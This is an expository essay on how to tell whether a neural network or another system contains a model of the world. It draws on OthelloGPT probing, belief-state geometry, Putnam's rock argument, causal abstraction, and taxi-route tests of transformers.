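In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. When a player traps a line of her opponent's discs between two of her own, the trapped discs flip to her colour. Every legal move must flip at least one disc, so a player who hears only a list of moves must track many colour changes to know which moves are legal.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next move in such lists. It had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 arbitrary symbols, one for each square where a player can move. The researchers did not give it the rules or show it a board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its first choice was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. When the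 researchers removed all training games that began with one chosen opening move out of the four possible, the error rate rose only to 0.02 per cent, so the network had not merely memorised games.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20 per cent. Non-linear probes, which were small networks, had an error rate of 1.7 per cent at the best layer, and 26.2 per cent on an untrained network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a non-linear probe might itself compute the board from the moves. The higher error rate on the untrained network is some evidence against this, though an untrained network may scramble the moves, making them harder for the probe to use.

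The editing experiment is stronger evidence. Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activations, layer by layer, until the probe reported a board with one square changed. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing or illegal move as an error. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. For altered boards that no legal game could reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have learned what to do in those positions by remembering similar games.

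In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. The network instead represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

| Probe | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear, for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
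| Non-linear, for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. This rule has the same form as a test of whether two colours match, so a linear probe can't compute it, even if it can read both the disc's owner and whose turn it is. "Mine" and "yours" suit the task better than "black" and "white" because the rules are the same for both players. Nanda and colleagues warn that a description that seems natural to a person may not be the one a network uses. This is a problem for a definition that relies on simplicity, because the researcher has to guess the right description before the model looks simple.

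The linear probes also made editing easier. Adding a single direction to the activations was enough to flip a disc, leaving 0.10 errors instead of 2.72. Adding another direction erased a disc, leaving 0.02 errors instead of 2.73.

Later work has confirmed the main result but weakened one of the original figures as evidence. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures how much of the board can be predicted from where players placed their discs, without working out any flips. The linear probe for black and white scores about 75 per cent, which is below this baseline, so it is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" recovers 92 per cent of what the flips add to the baseline. Li and colleagues had already noted that whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves, so occupancy was never part of a learned model in the strict sense.

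The board is probably a causal model of the game but not the whole explanation of the network's moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as updating its board and then using it to find the legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 onwards, the network often had the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. A shortcut may be enough when few empty squares are left. Edits to the board still worked in these positions, leaving 0.112 errors instead of 1.988, so Nanda and colleagues suspect that several mechanisms operate side by side.

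*MetaOthello* (2026) studies networks trained on more than one set of rules. A probe trained on games under one set can be used to edit boards under another nearly as well as the probe trained on that other set, even when the two probes' directions are only moderately similar. A successful edit therefore shows that the edited activations matter, but not that the probe has found the exact direction the network uses.

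### The shape of a set of beliefs

In Othello, the moves determine the board. But observations often leave the state of the world uncertain, so a good predictor has to track probabilities. A hidden Markov model is a standard way to generate such observations. It moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step, and the predictor receives only the symbols.

After each symbol, the correct belief changes by Bayes' rule, as in a consistent belief map. Each belief is also a point in space. For the railway signal, the points lie in a tetrahedron with one corner for each phase. The observer's seven belief states are its centre, its four corners, and the midpoints of two edges. They give only three predictions for the next colour (red, green or even odds), so a network that stored only its next prediction would merge the seven points into three groups.

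Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, predicted that a transformer would represent different beliefs about a process's hidden state differently, even when trained only to predict the next symbol. They first tested this on a process with three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief assigns a probability to each hidden state, and the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. They trained a transformer on the process's output, recorded the 64 activations at the end of the network for every input, and fitted a linear map from these activations to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations closely resembled the fractal.

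A linear map from 64 dimensions to two can produce many shapes, so they ran several controls. The fractal appeared gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, keeping the target shape but breaking its connection to the activations, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

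This process cannot show that the network represents more than its next prediction, because the beliefs and predictions contain the same information. A second process emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of these states. Distances between the correct beliefs explained 95 per cent of the variation in these distances, while distances between next-bit predictions explained 31 per cent. They found the full pattern only by combining all the layers, since the last layer needs only information relevant to the next bit.

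These results fit the definition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg only if the world includes the past symbols, because a belief depends on what the observer has seen and isn't a function of the present hidden state. The experiments also relied on regression, which shows that beliefs can be decoded from the network but not that the network uses them.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this and extends the result to ordinary language models. Six openly available language models received sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed, and had to work out each process from the sequence without further training. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak *R*² (the share of variation explained) between 0.83 and 0.99. Targeted edits to the part of the activations that the probes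 had identified left predictions about as good as before, while inserting an unrelated belief made them much worse.

Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the networks could predict nearly optimally, so the results do not show how often such beliefs form. The networks' outputs also seemed to use the beliefs imperfectly. The network they describe in most detail usually predicted about as well as a rule based on the last three to five letters, although its activations contained enough information to do better. The model inside such a network is temporary, because the process it models appears only in the prompt. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a model local if it applies only to some states of the world, and they suspect that general-purpose systems have only local models.

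*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses text closer to ordinary language. A network was trained on text influenced by a hidden variable with eight states arranged in a ring. A linear map could read beliefs about this variable from the network, though they were noisier than an ideal observer's. But a control network that had encountered the eight states equally often also did fairly well, because after enough words the text itself reveals the active state. The first network's *R*² was only about 0.08 higher, which the paper attributes to its having learned which state can follow which. Much of what a probe reads may therefore come from the network identifying the current state, and a smaller part from what it learned about how states change.

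A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot apply the updating rule once for every symbol in a long sequence. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a construction that combines the updates in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on, so the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. This shows that a transformer could do the computation, but trained transformers may do it differently. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the theory to several agents that exchange actions and perceptions, and derives each agent's beliefs as components of the beliefs of the whole. This begins to add the actions missing from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition.

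### Correlation across a range of environments

Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, proposed a much simpler criterion. An internal variable is about a feature of the world, relative to a set of environments, if one can predict the feature well from the variable throughout that set. In *Syntax vs semantics: alarm better example than thermostat*, the feature is whether anyone is inside a greenhouse that starts out empty, and there are four ways of detecting this. A door alarm goes off when someone opens the door and breaks a circuit. A heat camera responds to anything of roughly human size and temperature. A guard looks in from time to time, and a resourceful person with plenty of money does nothing but watch for intruders.

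All four do well against a careless burglar. But an intruder can avoid the door alarm by climbing through a window, and the wind can set it off by blowing the door open. The alarm's state matches the state of the circuit much more closely than it matches the presence of an intruder, so Armstrong concludes that if it means anything, it means something closer to "the circuit is broken". Someone can blind the camera with the right paint. The guard is harder to fool, and the resourceful person is harder still. Each succeeds in a much wider range of environments than the one before, but can fail in some where a simpler device works. For example, an intruder who paints over the camera and then walks in through the door will still set off the door alarm.

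The criterion requires neither a simple readout nor any effect on behaviour, so the robot's unconnected dial could meet it. In practice, it has to be combined with the other conditions. It adds the requirement to name the environments. Probing experiments also cover a particular range of environments, even when no one states it, because a probe's accuracy applies to the games or texts on which researchers tested it. Li and colleagues widened that range when they edited the network's activations to represent boards that no legal game can reach.

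In the railway yard, what the cable's state is about depends on the range of environments considered. While the signal works, the state matches both the light and the switch behind it. If the bulb burns out, the cable still carries red or green, but its state now matches only the switch. So if the range includes environments with broken bulbs, the state is about the switch.

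## Whether a mapping can be found for almost any system

Suppose someone leaves a cup of coffee in the yard office, where the air is at 20 degrees. The coffee starts at 84 degrees, and its excess over the room temperature halves at every step. If the signal is in phase 0 at the start, anyone can calculate its phase at every later step from the coffee's temperature *T*:

phase = log₂(64/(*T* − 20)) modulo 4,

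where "modulo 4" means the remainder after division by four.

| Temperature | Excess | Logarithm | Decoded phase | Signal's colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 64 | 0 | 0 | red |
| 52 | 32 | 1 | 1 | red |
| 36 | 16 | 2 | 2 | green |
| 28 | 8 | 3 | 3 | green |
| 24 | 4 | 4 | 0 | red |

The rule works forever if the coffee cools exactly like this. (A real cup would be within a ten-thousandth of a degree of room temperature after twenty steps.) But nothing connects the coffee to the signal, and hardly anyone would call it a model of the signal. If people can find such a map between nearly any two systems, they learn nothing about either system by finding one.

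The definitions disagree about the coffee:

| Definition | Does the coffee qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Map from the signal onto the coffee's states | no | the signal repeats after four steps and the coffee never does |
| Ashby's shared simplification | yes | grouping every fourth temperature gives a cycle of four |
| Bisimulation | yes, if an observer assigns each temperature a colour as its output | paired states always lead to paired states |
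| Attributed beliefs | yes | each temperature can stand for certainty about one phase |
| Recovery from choices | does not apply | the coffee takes no tasks |
| Decoding and use | no | the coffee receives nothing from the signal, and nothing uses its temperature |

The first definition excludes the coffee only because of the direction of the map. The decoding rule is a homomorphism from the coffee onto the signal, so under that definition the signal is a model of the coffee.

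### Newman's objection and Putnam's rock

The mathematician Max Newman raised a general version of this problem in 1928, in response to Bertrand Russell. Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the world outside our minds, meaning the pattern of relations among things and not what the things or the relations are. Newman replied that any collection of things can have any structure, provided there are enough of them. For example, if we define "precedes" to hold between a stapler and a mug, the mug and a boot, the boot and a key, and the key and the stapler, these four objects form a cycle like the signal's. In mathematics a relation is only a set of pairs, so this one exists as soon as the objects do. The claim that the office contains something with the signal's structure therefore means only that it contains at least four things. To claim more, Russell would have had to specify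 which relations count, which he could not do from structure alone.

A system that changes over time is less exposed to this objection, because a stapler doesn't turn into a mug. The system's own behaviour determines which state follows which. But an investigator can still choose how to group the states, and this freedom is enough for a similar argument by Hilary Putnam. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton without inputs. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument in detail. For a rock and the railway signal, it goes as follows:

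1. Watch the rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and divide this time into seven minutes.
2. Radiation and gravity from changing sources keep affecting the rock, so it never returns to exactly the same physical state. The states it passes through in one minute are therefore all different from those of any other minute.
3. Group the states of the first and fifth minutes together and call them phase 0. Call those of the second and sixth minutes phase 1, those of the third and seventh phase 2, and those of the fourth phase 3.
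4. The rock now goes through phases 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1 and 2, as the signal does.

The same procedure would make the rock match a signal with five phases, or any other timetable. Putnam was arguing against functionalism, the view that to have a mind is to have the right organisation. If a rock has every organisation, this view implies that it has a mind.

### What would have happened otherwise

Some critics reply that Putnam's groups of states are unnatural. Chalmers doesn't rely on this reply, because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that would support it. He objects instead that Putnam has matched only a single run. A system implements an automaton only if it would move from any state corresponding to phase 2 to one corresponding to phase 3, however it reached the first state. If the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock would have entered states that Putnam's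 map does not cover. The map also omits any state of the automaton that did not come up during those seven minutes.

The coffee passes this test. Rounding the logarithm down makes the rule cover every temperature above 20 degrees. At 60 degrees, for example, the logarithm is 0.68, which gives phase 0. One step later the coffee is at 40 degrees, the logarithm is 1.68, and the phase is 1. No matter how the coffee reached its current temperature, its next temperature corresponds to the next phase.

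Chalmers concedes that such cases are easy to find. In his terms, a system contains a clock if some part of it reliably goes through a series of different states, and a dial if some part stays in whatever state someone puts it in. He proves that any system with a dial and a clock that never runs out of new states implements every inputless automaton. For example, suppose the signal also has a night mode, in which it flashes on and off and never enters the four daytime phases. The cup's handle can serve as the dial. If it points left, the temperature gives the daytime phase as before. If it points right, the signal is "on" when the logarithm, rounded down, is even and "off" when it is odd. Every state of the signal then has a counterpart, and every transition is correct.

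Chalmers concludes that inputless automata are too simple to describe a mind. Their states form a few unbranching sequences, whereas a mind could have gone through many other sequences of states if its inputs had been different. Requiring the right response to inputs excludes the coffee. If a signaller can press a button that returns the signal to phase 0, the rule fails, because the button doesn't affect the coffee. If someone connects the button to a heater that brings the coffee back to 84 degrees, the rule works again. This seems right, since the cup is now a crude timer that restarts with the signal.

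Requiring a mapping to account for inputs does not rule out unwanted implementations either. Chalmers compares a machine that outputs zero for every number it receives with one that first checks whether the number is prime and then outputs zero regardless. If the first machine has a dial and keeps a record of all its inputs, it implements the second, because each possible record can be mapped to the state the second machine would have reached. He finds this result counterintuitive.

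His solution is to describe a system's state as a list of components. A different physical region must implement each component, and the components must interact correctly in every combination. He still finds false implementations, in which every component records the previous state of all the others. With three components, such a system would grow by a factor of about 5 × 10⁴⁷ in a hundred steps, so no real object works this way. He wants to exclude even these, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details open.

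This requirement excludes many strange maps, but only after someone has divided the target into components. The signal could have two components, colour and parity, where parity changes at every step and colour changes after each odd phase. The coffee fails to implement this version because it has only a temperature, but the notched wheel also fails because it has only a position. If the signal has a single component, its phase, both systems implement it.

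Others reject the appeal to counterfactuals. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argues that over a finite period every open system implements the sequence of states that an automaton goes through as it runs a program, which is a weaker claim than Putnam's. Chalmers mentions a related puzzle from Tim Maudlin, who asked how blocking a connection in an inactive part of a system could change the system's conscious experience. The puzzle seems less serious for models than for consciousness, since people often want a model in order to find out what would happen in other circumstances.

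### Causal connection and use

Another restriction would require a causal connection between the target and its model. This excludes the coffee, the rock and the signal in another town, but it still admits the cable in the yard and Thobani's suspension spring. The connection can also be brief. If a signaller pours the coffee just as the signal enters phase 0, the temperature matches the phase for the same reason that a stopwatch matches a race. The cup, its temperatures and the decoding rule are the same as before, but he would have poured the coffee later if the signal had been late. A causal requirement can therefore distinguish two cups in identical physical states, so under this requirement, examining a system's insides may not be enough to tell whether it contains a model.

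Suppose the signaller hangs a conversion chart beside the thermometer and uses it to find the phase whenever a wagon blocks his view. He is now using the coffee as a model. The coffee itself hasn't changed, but the chart now does the logarithm and the remainder, and the signaller acts on the result. If a definition requires use, the larger system of coffee, chart and signaller counts as a model, but the coffee alone does not.

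Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, say that for an internal state to represent a property, it must carry information about that property, and the system must use the information to perform its task. In a brain or a network, other parts of the system have to do the decoding, since there is no signaller with a chart. They point out that linear decodability is a decent sign that later parts can easily read the information. This gives researchers a reason other than taste to prefer simple maps, but applying it requires knowing what those later parts can compute. Whether something counts as use also depends on where one draws the system's boundary, as the signaller's cup shows.

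### Simple maps and their length

How simple a map is depends on how people describe the states of the two systems. A rule with a logarithm and a remainder looks more complicated than reading a phase from the angle of a wheel. But if the thermometer's scale showed the number of halvings instead of degrees, the rule would only be to divide by four and keep the remainder.

For neural networks, researchers usually settle the question by allowing only linear maps. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) offers a possible justification. The harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, so networks that solve it are more likely to resemble one another. The paper proves that, for networks with two common types of unit, minimal solutions to the same tasks are related by linear maps. This supports using linear maps to compare two such networks, but it doesn't imply that a map between a network and the world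 it models must also be linear.

One could instead measure the length of the map. Suppose the signal follows a list of a thousand colours that someone chose by tossing a coin. Writing out the list takes about 1,000 bits. The coffee never repeats a temperature, so a table that pairs temperatures with colours predicts the signal perfectly, but the table also takes about 1,000 bits because it contains all the information about the colours. If the list is on the paper strip, the map is only the rule "read the colour at the present position", which takes a few bits because the strip supplies almost all the information. In 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed a similar measure for probes, which counts the bits needed to specify the labels, including those needed for the probe.

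This seems the most promising restriction on maps, but it has two weaknesses. First, the length of a description depends on the language. Changing the language changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can exceed the length of a short map. Second, the measure does little to restrict maps when the target is simple. A few bits are enough to describe the four-phase signal, so using the coffee or the wheel cannot shorten the description much. The coffee's rule is also short, though it mainly contributes the instruction to count in fours, which would work equally well with any steady clock.

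### Any algorithm in any network

The same problem also arises in neural network research, in the swapping tests of causal abstraction. Network B in the yard, which always outputs the opposite of the earlier colour, passed only eight of the sixteen swaps for an algorithm that uses "same".

Now suppose the researcher describes the network's internal state using "same" and "latest colour" instead of "earlier colour" and "latest colour". This description loses nothing, because the earlier colour equals the latest one if "same" is true and is its opposite otherwise. But to change "same" while leaving the latest colour alone, she must change the earlier colour. If she runs the network on red, green and switches "same" from false to true, the earlier colour becomes green, and the network outputs red, as the algorithm predicts. All sixteen swaps now succeed, although the network still doesn't use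 any comparison of the two colours.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that researchers can do this very generally. If they may redescribe each layer with any reversible function, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- Different inputs produce different internal states at every layer.
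- Every layer has some possible state that would lead to each output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

In 1996, Chalmers required each component to have its own physical region to avoid a similar problem. If any global map could define the components, they would no longer add the intended structure. A reversible function that redescribes a whole layer is such a map. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions does not by itself show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is.

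Sutter and colleagues also tested whether researchers could find such maps in practice. In one task, a small network received two pairs of items and had to judge whether the pairs were alike, meaning that both matched or neither did. The most flexible maps reached over 80 per cent accuracy on the swaps even when the network was untrained, with random weights. In another task, language models had to supply the right name to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The flexible maps achieved nearly perfect accuracy on untrained models of every size. The proof does not cover these untrained networks, because they cannot solve the task, so maps can be found even where the theorem does not guarantee them.

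They call the resulting choice a dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that a network stores in another form, while those who allow any map can find whatever they look for. In the largest language model they tested, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, while the most flexible maps were accurate throughout. They see why this might favour linear maps but say they can't justify the intuition formally.

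### Replies to the new result

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and still count all these cases as implementation, because the maps give real control, at least in principle. Someone who knows the right map can change "same" in network B and get the predicted output. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much. A good explanation should also predict what a system will do with inputs that no one has tried. In their example, a child can tell whether two pairs of pictures are alike. If she really compares the items within each pair and then compares the results, she should also succeed when some of the pictures are replaced by arrows that point up or down. An arbitrary map fitted to the original pictures gives no reason to expect this.

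One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. A flexible map trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with different names. But their other maps worked on new inputs of the same kind, so success on held-out data is weak evidence unless the new cases differ from the old ones in some relevant way. Geiger and colleagues also suggest that the maps were strikingly hard to learn. This seems true of only one of the three algorithms for the task with pairs, the one in which the network supposedly copies the first item and then computes the answer. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were not flexible enough for that algorithm.

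*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that restricting the maps to linear ones does not remove the problem. It starts with a language model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are", and adds a neuron that registers whether the subject of a sentence is male or female but affects nothing. A linear map can combine this neuron with the direction in the model's internal states that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping the combined feature between sentences then makes it look as if a female subject causes the model to write "are", although the model follows no such rule. The paper proves that such a linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output, and it proves a version for rotations under stricter conditions.

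They found a more worrying case in a model that adds two-digit numbers. To add 27 and 64, the algorithm taught in schools carries a one from the units to the tens. Using a rotation followed by a linear map in two dimensions, they found a feature that seemed to represent this carried one. Replacing its value with the value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81, and such swaps often had the predicted effect. But deleting the two dimensions reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, and deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1. Changing the feature can therefore change the answer, but the model adds almost as accurately without it. They note that models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model hardly relies on the feature.

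For the carried feature, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, which the model does perform, the two directions could line up. A researcher can therefore look for signs that a map has joined two unrelated things, even when the map is linear and all the swaps succeed.

### A fact about the system or an observer's reading

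The philosopher John Searle drew a more general conclusion from the ease of finding maps. He claimed in 1990 that the molecules in his wall could be interpreted as running WordStar, a word processor of the time. In his view, a physical object is a computer only relative to someone who treats it as one, because computation is not intrinsic to physics. If the same holds for models, the notched wheel is a model of the signal only relative to someone who treats it as one, although it has its shape and weight whatever anyone thinks.

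Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, agrees that computation is not intrinsic to physical systems but thinks this does little harm. He accepts that a bucket of water implements whatever program the brain does, but considers the bucket irrelevant to psychology because it has no abilities, such as learning a language or planning a journey, for the program to explain. Similarly, one could grant that a map exists for the coffee but point out that the coffee does nothing the map would help to explain. One would then distinguish interesting models from uninteresting ones by whether there is behaviour for them to explain, rather than by the definition of a model.

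Chalmers holds that whether a physical system implements a given automaton is a matter of fact, although he allows that most systems implement more than one and that an observer can choose which to mention. Searle's wall almost certainly doesn't implement the program Searle describes, because its molecules would not make the right transitions if their states were different. Under most of the definitions of a model, whether one system models another is also a matter of fact once someone has specified the two systems, the map and the conditions.

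Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) offers a way to judge the choice of map as well. He holds that a pattern is really present in some data if there is a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone has noticed it. The description may contain errors. If the signal has shown "red, red, green, green" for years with an occasional fault, someone who knows the pattern can win bets against someone who does not. For Dennett, attributing beliefs to a person picks out a pattern of this kind, because it predicts her behaviour with far less calculation than physics would need. Attributing beliefs to the doorstop is no more useful for prediction than saying that it will stay where it is. Dennett also accepts that two observers may find different patterns in the same data, one simpler and one with fewer errors, and that no further fact decides which is the real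 one.

This answers Searle's wall example better than his general point. A map from the wall to WordStar would have to list the program's states one by one, so it would not shorten the description. But Searle could accept that the wheel's motion follows a real pattern that matches the signal's, and still say that only an observer makes one the model of the other. The match holds equally in both directions, but most people don't think the signal is a model of the wheel.

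Evidence can narrow this disagreement if the researcher chooses the map before testing it. She can move the signal forward by one phase and see whether the map still works. The map fails for the coffee, but for the wheel it works again once the camera has a clear view. She can also turn the wheel by hand while a wagon blocks the view. If the lamp changes, its colour depends on the wheel. For a trained network, she can repeat the search on an untrained one, as Sutter and colleagues did, and discount any success that appears in both. An observer who disagrees with her about the word "model" would get the same results. Searle could describe them all as facts about causes and correlations, and Dennett would see no further fact for the word to refer to. No experiment on the box could decide between them.

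## Whether good performance shows that a model is present

The wheel and the paper strip in the yard light the lamp in the same way as long as the signal keeps to its timetable. If the signal skips a phase, only the wheel catches up. Someone who thinks that behaviour settles whether a device has a model can therefore still distinguish the two boxes by what each would do in other circumstances. A harder case would be a fourth box containing a table that pairs every possible history of camera images with the colour the wheel would show. For as long as the table lasts, no test of the lamp can distinguish this box from the one with the wheel.

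If behaviour across enough tasks determines whether a system has a model, the wheel and the table either both have one or both lack one. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition of this kind, based only on outputs. A network that generates sequences has recovered its target if, after every valid sequence, it can produce all the valid continuations and no others. The theorem that transition probabilities can be recovered from an agent's choices also supports judging by behaviour, since it holds however the agent is built. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg disagree, holding that two systems can behave identically even though only one has a model.

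### Tables of histories and tables of positions

Their example was the program that predicts every position in noughts and crosses from a table of move sequences. If each game stops when someone wins, there are 549,946 possible sequences, counting the empty one, so a phone could store the table. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deny that the program has a model, partly because arguments about models in networks are usually about how the networks work, and often about whether they will perform well beyond the cases already tested.

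This program is a model under some formal definitions but not others. Players can reach the same position by making the same moves in a different order, and the table has a separate row for each order. No map from positions to rows can therefore commute with the moves, so the table is not a model in the structural sense. But it is bisimilar to the game, because making the same move from a matching row and position always leads to another matching row and position.

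The equation that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg propose does not by itself exclude the table. Suppose the program has one internal unit for each row, and that only the unit for the current row is active. A linear readout can then assign any board to any row, so the board is linearly decodable. The usual checks on probes would expose this, because a probe trained on some rows would do no better than chance on the others and would learn arbitrary labels as easily as real boards.

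Whether a lookup table is a model depends on what its rows stand for. Players can reach only 5,478 positions in noughts and crosses. A programmer could give each position its own row and list in it the row that each possible move leads to. The table would then copy the game's transitions exactly, so it would meet the structural definition.

### How fast a table of histories grows

A common reply is that a table of histories would be far too large for any complicated target. In the yard, the signal may have started in any of four phases, and a wagon may or may not block the view at each step, so there are up to 4 × 2ⁿ possible histories after *n* steps. That is about four million histories for 20 steps and 5 × 10³⁰ for 100, whereas the wheel does the same job as the table with four notches.

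The Manhattan street map that Vafa and colleagues used in 2024 allows a similar count. It has 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, an average of just over two ways out of each intersection. With two choices at every turn, there are about a billion routes of 30 turns from a single starting point, and about 6 × 10²⁹ routes of 99 turns. Their largest neural network had 1.5 billion parameters. It cannot have stored a separate answer for each route, so if it gives legal directions after nearly all of them, it must use some regularity in the streets.

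This argument shows that the rule behind the answers is much shorter than a list of them. It does not show that the network merges histories, since a network can be in a different internal state after every route and still apply one compact rule to all of them. It also does not show that the rule tracks the target's state. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a tiny program that holds no information about the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

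The reply also fails for small targets such as noughts and crosses, and it does not settle what the word "model" means. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a list of all sensible conversations of a certain length. He accepted that nobody could build it, but he needed only its possibility to argue that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour. One can argue in the same way about models. Someone who wants to know what is inside an actual brain or network can ignore the giant table, but still has to find out which compact rule the brain or network uses.

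### Robots that succeed without an apparent model

Very simple devices raise the opposite problem. In his book *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described imaginary carts with two light sensors at the front and a motor for each of two wheels. In one cart, each sensor is wired to the motor on the opposite side, and more light makes the motor turn faster. If a lamp is on the left, the left sensor receives more light, the right wheel speeds up, and the cart turns left towards the lamp. In a second cart, each sensor is wired to the motor on its own side, so the cart turns away. An observer might describe the first cart as hunting the lamp and the second as afraid of it, although in each cart only two wires connect the sensors to the motors.

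The cart has no memory, and anything a probe could read from its wires is already in its sensors. It therefore has no learned model in the sense of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. An observer could still attribute beliefs to it, but an observer could also attribute beliefs to a doorstop. If attributed beliefs are enough for a model, the claim that every successful agent needs one is therefore nearly trivial. The claim is false if a model must add something to the present input.

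The cart does not contradict the theorems about controllers and general agents, because it does not meet their conditions. It has one task, and the lamp's light is enough to steer it at every moment. If a screen blocks the lamp, the cart can no longer steer towards it. To keep going in the right direction, the cart would need some internal state that depended on what it had sensed earlier.

In a less obvious case, Randall Beer studied simulated agents that moved left and right beneath falling objects and had to catch circles and avoid diamonds. He evolved their small neural networks by selection rather than designing them. A successful agent moved back and forth under an object before settling beneath it or moving away. Beer explained this behaviour through the combined dynamics of the agent and its surroundings, without treating any part of the network as a representation of a circle or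 a diamond.

This is good evidence that an agent can tell two shapes apart without storing a picture of either. It is weaker evidence for the absence of a model than the cart is, because the agent's network has internal states that depend on its past, and some combination of them might carry information that the present input lacks. Showing that the agent has no model requires analyzing its network as well as its performance.

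### Testing a network's street map from outside

In a 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues examined what can be learned from a transformer's behaviour by testing more than its next step. They trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southwest". There were three sets of routes: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with slightly altered distances, and random walks.

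By ordinary standards the networks did very well. Nearly all their next turns were legal, and 96 to 99 per cent of their complete routes were valid. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97 per cent of the time. A linear probe also identified the taxi's current intersection in more than 90 per cent of cases.

Their two new tests apply the Myhill–Nerode idea that histories are equivalent if they allow the same continuations:

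- The compression test takes two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, and checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both.
- The distinction test takes two routes that lead to different situations, and compares the continuations that the network accepts after only one of them with those that are legal after only one. Precision is the share of the network's differences that are real, and recall is the share of the real differences that it captures.

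The network counts as accepting a continuation if it gives each turn a probability above 1 per cent.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by each network's routes. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and added false streets only when a route could not fit the real ones. For the random-walk network, the map contained streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. To check whether scattered errors could explain this, they corrupted correct routes at the same error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

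The networks also performed poorly on detours. When the researchers replaced three quarters of the turns with random legal ones, the random-walk network completed 74 per cent of its routes, and the other two completed none. When they instead used the legal turns that the random-walk network ranked lowest, it completed 51 per cent.

They gave similar tests to language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but scored only 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction recall. The highest compression score among the eight models was 0.53. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores don't show how current systems would perform. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a related approach to newer models, including GPT-5, and scores both invariance and accuracy on problems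 about orderings.

Other researchers have repeated the taxi test with different training methods. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), all the networks again scored 100 per cent for legal next turns, but those trained to predict their own next internal state planned better and had more compact representations. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) also reports improved compression. The longer tests therefore distinguish networks that the score for legal next turns does not.

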